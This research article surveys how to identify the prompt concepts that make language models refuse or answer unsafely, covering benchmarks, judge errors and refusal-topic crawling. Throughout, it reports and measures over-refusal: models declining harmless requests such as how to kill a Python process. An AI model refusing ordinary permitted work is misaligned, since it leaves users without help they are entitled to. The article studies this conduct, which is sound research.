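# Finding the input concepts that consistently lead a language model to unsafe or safe responses

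## What a global explanation of safety behaviour claims

A large language model generates text in reply to a written prompt. Developers train most chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline some others, such as requests for help with violence. A global explanation of a model's safety behaviour describes what in a prompt makes a harmful answer, a biased answer or a refusal more or less likely across many prompts. The more familiar kind of explanation covers a single reply.

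The wider scope is hard because harmless and unsafe prompts can share a word. "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a running program, while another prompt asks how to kill a person. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the *XSTest* test suite from pairs like this. They wrote 250 harmless questions that use similar words to dangerous ones, then made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as little as possible, such as the target of the verb. Some of the 2023 models they tested declined many of the harmless questions, and the team suspected that these models followed crude rules leading straight from "killing" to refusal.

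Individual replies do not settle whether a given model follows such a rule. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) prints a reply that declines the Python question and recommends terminating processes "in a safe and responsible manner". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports no refusals in eight attempts at the same question with Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both observations concern one prompt, but a statement about "kill" in general has to cover prompts about weeds, video games, time at the airport and murder, and it has to name the model.

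### The basic terms

A local explanation explains why the model gave its response to one particular prompt. It often consists of attributions, which are numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to a chosen property of the output. For a refusal of the Python question, "kill" might get a large positive number and "Python" a small negative one. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works, describes several ways to compute these numbers. Some methods change or remove tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes) and record how the output changes. Others use the model's own mathematics to calculate how sensitive the output is to each token. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a stated population of prompts, and a collection of local explanations does not automatically provide one.

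A concept is a unit of meaning in the input. It can be a content word, a topic, the user's identity or an intention, and each method defines it differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, sorts prompts by intent into benign, malicious and dual-use. A dual-use request looks legitimate, but the answer could also serve harm. The paper shows two prompts that ask for the same technical information, but the wording of only one suggests a harmful purpose. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. A method that counts only single content words as concepts could easily miss the difference between these prompts.

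A trigger is a concept whose presence changes the probability of a stated outcome across many prompts. Other writers use the word differently. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tags each prompt in its benchmark with the key words that may cause a refusal, so the tagged words are candidate triggers whose effects still have to be measured. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the cues that remain in a harmful training prompt after the openly harmful words are removed. That definition excludes "kill" itself but could include the harmless phrasing around it.

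A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request. An unsafe response is one that a judge labels harmful under a stated policy. The judge can be a classifier, another language model or a person.

Some methods examine the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer as it processes a prompt. A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. For example, a model is more likely to refuse when its hidden states are further along a refusal direction. There may be several refusal directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct ones for different categories of refusal.

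### Four outcomes, and why "unsafe" is not "not refused"

Crossing the kind of request with the model's reaction gives four outcomes.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Possibly an unsafe response | Intended refusal |
| **Harmless request** | Intended answer | Over-refusal |

A response that isn't a refusal can still be safe, as the bottom row shows, though people who study refusals sometimes write as though every such response were unsafe. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the Python question to make this point. A reply that explains the command and one that declines to assist with violence are both harmless, so a judge that checks only for harm gives them the same label.

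The team measured how much error comes from confusing safe responses with refusals. Llama-Guard2, a classifier for harmful content, scored 90.8 out of 100 at detecting harmful responses (on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms). When the team counted every response it labelled safe as a refusal, it scored 64.1 at detecting refusals. GPT-4, with a prompt that asked about refusal directly, scored 98.1.

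The top row also has gaps. Under the OpenAI approach, a model may respond to a restricted request with general guidance that leaves out operational detail, which is neither a refusal nor a policy violation. A model can also produce degenerate repetition or an answer too unclear to classify. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels these outputs separately, so its rates of refusal and harmful compliance need not sum to one.

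Whether a response states a refusal is also a poor guide to whether the model complied. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, note that models sometimes state a refusal and then do the task, or agree and then don't do it, so they label responses by what the model delivers. By that standard, 16 models complied with 200 harmful prompts 21% of the time, 17% in full and 4% in part. This figure still measures only whether the model delivered what the user asked for, which a harm policy may not count as unsafe.

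A concept can affect refusal and harm differently. Suppose that adding "kill" to harmless prompts raises refusals from 2% to 30%. Every extra refusal replaces a harmless answer, so the rate of unsafe responses does not change. It is easy to assume that a concept that raises refusal also reduces harm, because most of the direct evidence is about refusals and harm classifiers, and relatively little is about what leads a model to give a harmful answer.

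### The parts of a complete claim

A global claim is complete when it has this form: in model M, on prompts from population D, concept c changes the probability of outcome Y, as judge J labels it, by an amount Δ, with an interval around Δ. In symbols,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,p(Y \mid x_{c}) - p(Y \mid x_{\neg c})\,\right]$$

Here $x_c$ is a prompt that contains the concept, and $x_{\neg c}$ is the same prompt without it, with as little else changed as possible. The term $p(Y \mid x)$ is the probability that J labels M's response to x as Y. It is a probability because models usually generate text with some randomness, so M may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from D.

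Each part of the form is needed. Without M, the claim may be true of one model and false of another. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows replies to the Python question from three versions of Llama-2-7B that differ in how much of their training included reflection on a request's safety. One refuses, one advises against killing the process, and one explains how to do it. M also has to include the model's settings. In the XSTest experiments, the same Llama 2 network fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and 14% without it.

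A claim about what a model does "in general" needs D to define which prompts it covers. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) ranks words by their effect on an internal signal of refusal. For one model, the rankings from two sets of harmless prompts had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A claim based on a benchmark of trick questions might therefore fail on ordinary prompts, even for the same model.

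An explanation needs to define the concept and specify what replaces it in the comparison prompt, because "we tested the concept of killing" could describe several different tests. If the prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", deleting "kill" makes it ungrammatical, and any change in the response may be due to the broken grammar. Replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the request intact. Replacing the process with a person keeps "kill" but changes the request altogether, so that comparison measures the effect of the target.

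The behaviour Y has to be defined exactly, even when it is as simple as refusal. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model mixes declining with answering. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

Measured behaviour also depends on who or what judges the responses. The XSTest figures above come from human annotators. On the same responses, a simple program that searched for stock apologies put refusals at 48.4%, and GPT-4 as judge found 30.4% full and 5.6% partial refusals. The program also counted one of GPT-4's replies as a refusal because it began with condolences for a dead hamster. Claims about harm rest on a less reliable label than claims about refusal, partly because policies disagree about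 what is harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with a "controversial" label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Its strict mode counts those cases as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe, so switching modes could create or remove a trigger even when the model's responses stay the same. Human annotators also agree less about harm. In the WildGuard annotations, agreement beyond chance was 0.72 for refusal but 0.50 for harmfulness of the response (1 is perfect).

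Finally, the claim includes the size of the effect and a confidence interval. "Kill triggers refusal" could mean that the refusal rate rises by one percentage point or by sixty, and only the larger rise would worry a developer. The interval shows how precise the estimate is. With zero refusals in eight attempts, the exact 95% interval for the underlying refusal rate runs from 0 to about 37%. A model that refused the Python question one time in four would still answer it eight times in a row about one time in ten.

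### Common, predictive or causal

The word "changes" in the form above is causal, but much of the talk about triggers is looser. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (May 2025), Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady introduced ConceptX, a method that assigns attributions to content words in single prompts. As future work, they proposed scaling it up to global explanations by "identifying which input concepts consistently trigger safe vs. unsafe or biased vs. neutral responses". This states the task clearly but leaves "consistently trigger" open to several readings.

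One reading is that the concept is common among unsafe cases, so $P(c \mid Y)$ is high. This is the easiest reading to measure and the least informative. For example, the word "how" probably occurs in most prompts that get an unsafe response, because it is common in prompts of every kind.

A stronger reading is that the concept predicts the outcome, meaning that $P(Y \mid c)$ is higher than $P(Y \mid \neg c)$. This can be true even if the concept is a word, such as "kill", that has no effect on the response. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to hurt someone and 5% of all other requests, regardless of wording, and that 90% of prompts with "kill" ask for harm to a person, compared with 10% of prompts without it. The model then refuses 86% of prompts with "kill" and 14% of the others. The word predicts refusal well, although replacing it with a synonym would change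 nothing. If the same model is used at a help desk for programmers, where 98% of prompts with "kill" are about processes, the refusal rate for those prompts falls to about 7%, and the word loses most of its predictive value.

The causal reading requires that the outcome change when someone edits the concept and keeps the rest of the prompt as constant as possible. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by appending one harm-related word, irrelevant to the request, to prompts that eight models had otherwise answered. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. This is decent evidence that words can cause refusals by themselves, but it concerns only refusal, and a stray word at the end of a prompt differs somewhat from a word that is part of the request.

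The reading needed depends on the use. A predictor is enough for forecasting refusals as long as the population of prompts stays the same. Anyone who plans to rewrite prompts or change the training data needs to know the causal effect, because editing a concept that only predicts refusals may not change the model's behaviour.

A concept that consistently leads a model to unsafe or safe responses must have that effect across prompts, not only on average. An average rise of 20 points could come from a modest increase on every prompt, or from a complete reversal on one prompt in five and no effect on the rest. Only the first effect is consistent, so a global explanation should report the spread across prompts as well as the average.

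Getting from the 2025 proposal to a claim of the complete form takes several steps, each of which can go wrong. Researchers first define the outcome and assemble prompts that represent the population. They then choose candidate concepts, score them within single prompts, combine the scores and try to compress the result into rules. Combining scores from single prompts often produces an unreliable summary, and matched edits across many prompts measure a concept's effect more directly. Researchers can also use the model's hidden states, where a direction can rank words by their effect on refusal and similar tools can probe whether one internal mechanism accounts for unsafe answers. Finally, they test the explanation on prompts that weren't used to build it.

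## Defining the outcome and assembling the prompts

Researchers have to decide which responses to count before they look for the concepts that trigger them. A developer whose users complain about needless refusals would count refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals), while one worried about misuse would count harmful answers. These outcomes need different judges, because a harm classifier doesn't distinguish refusals from harmless answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore uses the harm classifier LlamaGuard-3 to count harmful answers and a search for stock phrases to count over-refusals.

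Phrase searches take little compute, but they work poorly on recent models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six commercial models, and two models from other developers judged every reply. The judges classified 20.9% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while a phrase search classified 32.8% as refusals, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which declines in more conversational language, the judges found 11.5% and the search found 7.0%. Phrase searches are even worse at finding harmful answers, and the one in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) missed most of them.

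A refusal may also come from a separate classifier, which some providers run and which can stop a request before the model answers. In Jordan's test, such a classifier stopped 794 of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. A word could therefore cause a product to refuse requests without affecting the model inside it, so researchers making a global claim need to specify whether it is about the product or the model.

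### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, with 25 harmless questions for each of ten ways a question can resemble a dangerous request. Some questions use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", or a figure of speech, such as killing time. Others use a violent verb for a harmless target, such as gutting a fish, or for something that happens in a game or film. The rest ask about definitions of dangerous things, historical events, discrimination where either the group or the complaint is nonsense, or personal details of public and fictional figures. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, most of which match one harmless question, though some match two.

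The matched prompts keep the suspicious word constant while changing its meaning. A model that refuses to help kill either a process or a person may be reacting to the word "kill", but one that refuses only the question about the person must be using something else in the prompt. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts and partly refused the other one, but it also refused many of the harmless questions. Mistral-7B without a safety prompt answered nearly all the harmless questions but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe prompts.

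XSTest is less useful for measuring the effect of a particular word, because its paired prompts keep the word and change the request. XSTest also varies its vocabulary by design, so many words appear in too few prompts to estimate their effects. Results by type of question are more informative. Llama 2 fully refused 96% of questions set in a safe context, such as a game, but only 12% of those about public figures and institutions. With 25 questions per type, though, a single response changes the rate by four percentage points.

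*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound harmful but be safe to answer. Three other models labeled the rewrites, and the team kept those that a majority labeled safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, to which the team added 600 harmful ones to identify models that answer everything. A smaller hard subset contains the harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

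The team estimates that the vote wrongly accepts 16% of harmful prompts. If 10% of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too. That is 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. The true number is probably lower, since the team puts the harmful share of the rewrites below 10%. But models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting prompts that models refused would concentrate the mistakes in the hard subset, and some of its apparent over-refusals may be correct refusals.

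### How the choice of prompts changes the answer

Jordan's results from August 2026 show how much refusal rates depend on the prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused in its own words. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and HarmBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench |
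|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

The figures for Opus 5 leave out the provider's classifier, which stopped a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts and 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts. XSTest is now too easy to show much about what triggers refusals in these models, since 0.4% of its 250 questions is one question. OR-Bench's hard subset still produces refusals, but its rates are a poor guide to everyday use because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that models had refused.

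No single over-refusal rate describes any of the models in the following two studies. Ordinary questions can produce almost no refusals. *HealMed* (2026) reports rates between 0 and 0.44% for four commercial models on medical questions in nine languages, although it counts only explicit refusals that give no substantive information. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the biology research prompts and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% when the researchers changed the framing of the prompts.

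The prompt set should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, although many safety benchmarks contain only harmful ones. Suppose that "kill" appears in 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, and that a model refuses 98% of the requests with the word and 98% of those without it. A list of common words in refused prompts would include "kill", but comparing prompts with and without the word would show no effect. The model might still refuse every harmless question that contains "kill", which can't be tested with this prompt set because all its requests are harmful. The set also leaves out the most common kind of safe response, an ordinary answer to an ordinary question.

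A test that uses only harmful prompts can record an improvement and miss that the model also refuses more harmless prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of the models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless lookalikes. One harmless prompt asked about eliminating jobs at a company, while its harmful counterpart asked about "terminating" disliked people. The refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together during training.

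Harmful prompts do allow comparisons among harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorted such requests by keyword and found the highest compliance rate, 45.9%, for copyright. This is useful evidence of what models will answer, but policies differ on whether reproducing copyrighted text is unsafe.

Combining harmful and harmless prompts from different sources creates another problem, because each source has its own vocabulary. When Cui and colleagues used Mixtral to write the OR-Bench prompts, they told it to avoid "but", "however", "legal" and "safe", along with fictional settings. If a researcher adds everyday questions to OR-Bench's hard subset so that the data contain plenty of answers as well as refusals, "but" will be common in the everyday questions and should be rare in the OR-Bench prompts. The model will then answer prompts containing "but" more often, but only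 because Mixtral was told to avoid the word. Likewise, any word that Mixtral overuses will look like a refusal trigger. Comparing prompts with and without the word within each source removes this error.

Selecting prompts by outcome can produce a false effect even within one source. For example, suppose that 10% of 10,000 harmless prompts contain "kill" and 10% ask for personal details, independently of each other. Older models refuse every prompt with either feature and no others. A new model refuses half the requests for personal details, whether or not they contain "kill", and nothing else. Across all the prompts, it therefore refuses 5% of those with "kill" and 5% of those without. Keeping only the prompts that the older models refused leaves 1,000 with "kill", of which 100 ask for personal details, and 900 without it, all of which ask for personal details. On this subset, the new model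 refuses 5% of the prompts with "kill" and 50% of the others, so the word seems to prevent refusals even though it has no effect on them.

### How many responses to collect

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, partly because of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and collected 20 responses to each prompt, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got responses with different labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance). At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts still got responses with different labels, partly because of small numerical differences between runs.

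Some of the label changes came from the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, 32% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B changed label, compared with 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges also affected Jordan's results from resampling harmless prompts that models had refused once. The share of these prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused and sometimes answered ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan treated replies on which the judges disagreed.

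Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and ten when combining temperatures. This advice is for finding the most common label, but a global explanation needs the probability of each label. If a word raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 40%, the most common label is still "answered", so it doesn't show the word's effect.

More responses per prompt are also not always the best use of a budget. With $n$ randomly chosen prompts and $k$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

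$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true rates between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of responses to the same prompt. Raising $k$ reduces only the second term. For the average alone, one response to each of 1,000 prompts is therefore at least as good as ten responses to each of 100. Repeated responses become necessary when the claim is about consistency, since a single response can't show whether a word has a small effect on every prompt or a large effect on a few.

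Confidence intervals also have to distinguish repeated responses to one prompt from responses to different prompts. RefusalBench collects five responses per prompt and computes its intervals as if all 180 responses in a condition were independent. These intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about new biology prompts, because five responses to one prompt contain less information than one response to each of five prompts.

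### When the judge creates the trigger

Automated harm judges vary a lot in quality. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five language models on whether a response was harmful matched the majority vote of three people in 89.6% of 500 cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four harm judges with human labels on 6,642 responses and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. This test was harder than most because many responses came from attempts to bypass refusals, and people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, since on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges agreed unanimously on only about 22% of responses, so their majority vote usually overruled one of them.

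A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses it doesn't flag. If both are the same with and without a word in the prompt, the word's observed effect equals its true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the judge's errors shrink real effects but don't create an effect where there is none.

The more serious problem is a judge whose errors depend on the content. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested automated judges on Chinese safety questions. One of them, PolyGuard, disagreed with the reference labels on 32.1% of responses about unethical content and 94.6% of those about violence and terrorism. Individual words can also cause errors, as when a classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) flagged harmless prompts containing "charge" or "punish". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a hate-speech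 classifier that catches implicit hate mainly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also cause its false alarms. With this classifier as judge, naming a group in a prompt could appear to make a model hateful if the model repeats the name in a harmless answer.

An example shows how large the false effect can be. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts, whether or not they contain a certain word. The judge's sensitivity is 90% in both cases, but its specificity is 95% without the word and 85% with it.

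| Per 10,000 responses | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 500 | 500 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Safe but flagged | 475 | 1,425 |
| Observed unsafe rate | 9.25% | 18.75% |

The word appears to double the rate of unsafe responses, but the judge's false alarms account for the whole increase. More prompts would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. The error also carries over into later steps, such as searching for a small prompt edit that changes the judge's label (a prompt-counterfactual explanation) or extracting rules from a harm classifier. The numbers in this example are invented, but a specificity of 85% is realistic. In *SARSteer* (2025), an automated judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses and also 43 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86%. *SARSteer* attributes these false alarms to surface cues about the topic.

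A standard correction from epidemiology recovers the true rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The formula comes from setting the observed rate equal to the share of responses that are unsafe and flagged by the judge plus the share that are safe but flagged by mistake, then solving for $p$. Without the word, it gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.05. With the word, it gives (0.1875 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.05. The corrected rates are equal, so the word no longer looks like a trigger.

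In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain when the correction works. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than one, meaning the judge is better than guessing. Researchers estimate both numbers from a calibration set, a sample of responses labeled by both humans and the judge. The unsafe rate may differ between the calibration set and the test, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and assumes that the calibration and test samples are independent.

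For triggers, the requirement of equal error rates means that researchers need to calibrate the judge separately on prompts with and without the word. In the example, pooling equal numbers of both might give a single specificity estimate of 90%. The corrected rates would then be about −1% and 11%, a difference of almost 12 points, which is worse than the 9.5 points before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of failure in comparisons between language models. On one set of biology questions, a shared calibration gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. The problem gets worse with poor judges because the correction's denominator is smaller, which magnifies any mismatch in calibration.

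Separate calibration can require a lot of human labelling. If the estimate of 85% specificity came from 100 safe responses, uncertainty in that number alone would give the corrected 5% a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. The calibration set must also include responses the judge passed, both safe and unsafe, as well as those it flagged. Sometimes it is better to skip the correction and have people label a random sample of the test responses. Lee and colleagues compared these options on a set of human preferences between chatbots. For every judge they tried, direct human labels gave a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

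### Records to keep

To check a claimed trigger, readers need to know exactly which system produced the responses. The record should give the model's version and date, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's full study did not point to a fixed version, so repeating the study would test whatever the providers now run under those names. The record should also include the full system prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of responses per prompt, and any separate classifier that could block a request.

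A study should also record the judge's version, its instructions and the rule for settling disagreements, along with the revision of each prompt dataset and any filtering. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does most of this for its over-refusal tests. It fixes the revision of each dataset, names DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and uses OR-Bench's instructions word for word. Its version of XSTest has 214 harmless prompts, not 250, so a benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the prompts. Saving each response with its prompt lets someone else apply a better judge later without running the model again.

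## Choosing and discovering candidate concepts

A global explanation can only include concepts from its list of candidates. If the list consists of single words, researchers may find that "kill" makes the model refuse more often, but they can't find that questions about another person's movements have the same effect. The table shows what researchers might record with each of six kinds of unit for an invented prompt, "When does my ex walk home, and which streets have no cameras?"

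| Unit | What it might record | What it misses | Who decides that two wordings match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content word | "ex", "walk", "home", "streets", "cameras" | Meaning that depends on how words combine | Whoever sets the matching rule, such as whether "walks" counts as "walk" |
| Sentence | The whole question | Patterns across prompts, since few sentences recur | The model that measures how similar sentences are |
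| Written phrase | "Asks how to follow someone unnoticed" | Concepts that the phrase's writer didn't think of | The person or model that checks each prompt against the phrase |
| Scored property | Privacy sensitivity: 4 out of 5 | Differences between prompts with the same score | Whoever assigns the scores |
| Harm category | "Privacy" | Harmless requests, and harms outside the policy | The policy's writers and whoever applies it |
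| Internal feature | Feature 812, active on texts about following people | Concepts that no single feature tracks | The network's training, then whoever labels the feature |

Content words, the unit in ConceptX, are easy to count and replace, but a list of them leaves out negation and hedging. "How do I hurt my brother?" and "How do I not hurt my brother?" contain the same content words. In "I'm not sure this is legal, but can I change the locks on my tenant?", the words "sure" and "legal" would suggest confidence and lawfulness on their own. In the prompt about the ex, every word is harmless, and the apparent intention to follow someone comes from all of them together.

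A word's attribution can also depend on context that a list of words leaves out. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. In one preferred answer about coping with stress, "alcohol" had the largest positive attribution, 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the next largest. According to the paper, this is because the answer mentioned alcohol to correct the user. A list of words that make answers popular would include "alcohol" without showing that the answer was correcting the user.

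*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) uses sentences as concepts because a word is ambiguous until it is part of a complete thought. The method estimates which sentences in a prompt influenced a chosen sentence in the response. Sentences keep their negations and hedges, but they are too large a unit for short prompts. "How do I kill a Python process?" is one sentence, so the method could only find that the whole prompt mattered.

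Written phrases can be as specific as a sentence and still apply to many prompts. An older study of speeches in the US Congress found that "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, which doesn't show whether they were praising or attacking the companies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) obtained the phrase "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices" from similar data. Phrases can also be too broad to be useful. When Movva and colleagues used a rival method to predict restaurant ratings, one of its best predictors was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which mostly restates that the rating was low. "Asks for something dangerous" would be an equally unhelpful explanation of refusals. The rule-extraction method CLoVE also uses written concepts.

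RuleSHAP uses scored properties, which can express degree and let researchers score a new topic without adding a concept to the list. However, if two topics have the same scores, the scores can't explain why a model refuses one and answers the other. Harm categories make results easy to compare with a developer's policy, but they can't explain why a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?", which belongs to no harm category.

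Internal features differ from the other units because nobody specifies them in advance. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) define a feature as one of the numbers that a network uses to represent an input, and a concept as a quality that people can describe in words. A feature is interpretable if its value shows whether a single concept is present. Features can capture some of what word lists miss. For example, one feature from the congressional speeches responds to phrases that emphasise negation or absence, and another responds to criticism of Congress for inaction, such as "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do".

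### Finding the topics that a model refuses

Benchmarks contain only the topics their writers thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) proposes refusal discovery, the task of finding every topic a model refuses to discuss. Its crawler gets the model to list sensitive terms related to a starting term, removes duplicates, and checks which new terms the model refuses. Each refused term can then become a starting term.

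To check a term, the crawler has the model write six requests about it and then answer them. The term counts as refused if the model declines at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them. If the six outcomes are independent, a term that the model refuses 25% of the time still has about a one in six chance of counting as refused, so a long crawl will collect some terms that the model usually answers.

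An earlier version of the check put each term into a fixed question, such as "What do you think of [topic]?" It detected refusals about fraud and misinformation but missed refusals caused by the form of a request. For example, a model may decline an incomplete request because it lacks the information to help, but it has no reason to decline a question about incomplete requests. Having the model write realistic requests instead fixed much of this problem.

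The team also had trouble deciding which terms meant the same thing. They compared the terms' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and labelled 154 pairs by hand to choose a similarity threshold. No threshold worked well, because an unrelated phrase could score higher than a more specific phrase about the same topic. They eventually used a language model to group the refused terms into topics, so the number of topics depends partly on how finely that model divides them.

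The first test used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics in ten categories. The paper's abstract reports that the crawler found 31 topics within 1,000 prompts, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the reported recall (the share of known topics found) of 0.83. Directly asking the model for its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler's advantage on this model was small. Both methods found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses and privacy. Most of the topics that both missed were conversational, such as a user sharing a dream. Some of these may not be real misses, since the finished model may answer some requests it was trained to refuse.

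The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained further for reasoning. It found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and protests. Directly asking the model for its forbidden topics didn't reveal these refusals, and the crawl of Llama-3.3-70B found none on the same three subjects. Across the tested models, refusals were similar for illegal activities but differed strongly for politics.

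DeepSeek-R1-70B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in 96% of the refusals the team examined, it ended the reasoning immediately. Empty reasoning predicted refusal only moderately well, because 40% of responses with empty reasoning were not refusals. Some of these were brief ordinary answers, and others were longer answers that followed official Party positions. A crawler that looks only for refusals would count a topic as permitted even if every answer about it is biased. When the team forced empty reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, although its internal scores did shift towards refusal.

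Rager and colleagues also crawled Perplexity-R1-1776-70B, which the company Perplexity derived from DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove this censorship. Perplexity's own benchmark, a fixed set of prompts, had found no political censorship. The crawler found refusals in ten groups of topics, but only in a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power. The full-precision version refused none of these topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the quantized version, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025. The benchmark had missed the problem because Perplexity ran it on a version that its customers weren't using. A crawl of the full-precision version would have missed it too.

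A list of refused topics is not yet a global explanation. The method has no comparison group, so a model that refuses requests about "drug use" may be reacting to the particular requests it wrote, some of which could be harmful. Rager and colleagues also note that the crawler can't distinguish refusals that developers trained deliberately from those that spread from other training. The crawler keeps only topics that the model refuses, so it discards topics that regularly produce harmful answers.

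### Describing the difference between two sets of prompts

Researchers who already have prompts with labelled responses can look for differences between the groups. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system for this task, which they call D5. The user supplies two sets of texts and a goal, such as comparing complaints about two airlines. One language model reads samples from both sets and proposes 60 descriptions, such as "mentions lack of legroom". Another checks the descriptions against individual texts, and the system keeps those that are true significantly more often in one set. The score of a description $h$ is

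$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets and $T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of text $x$.

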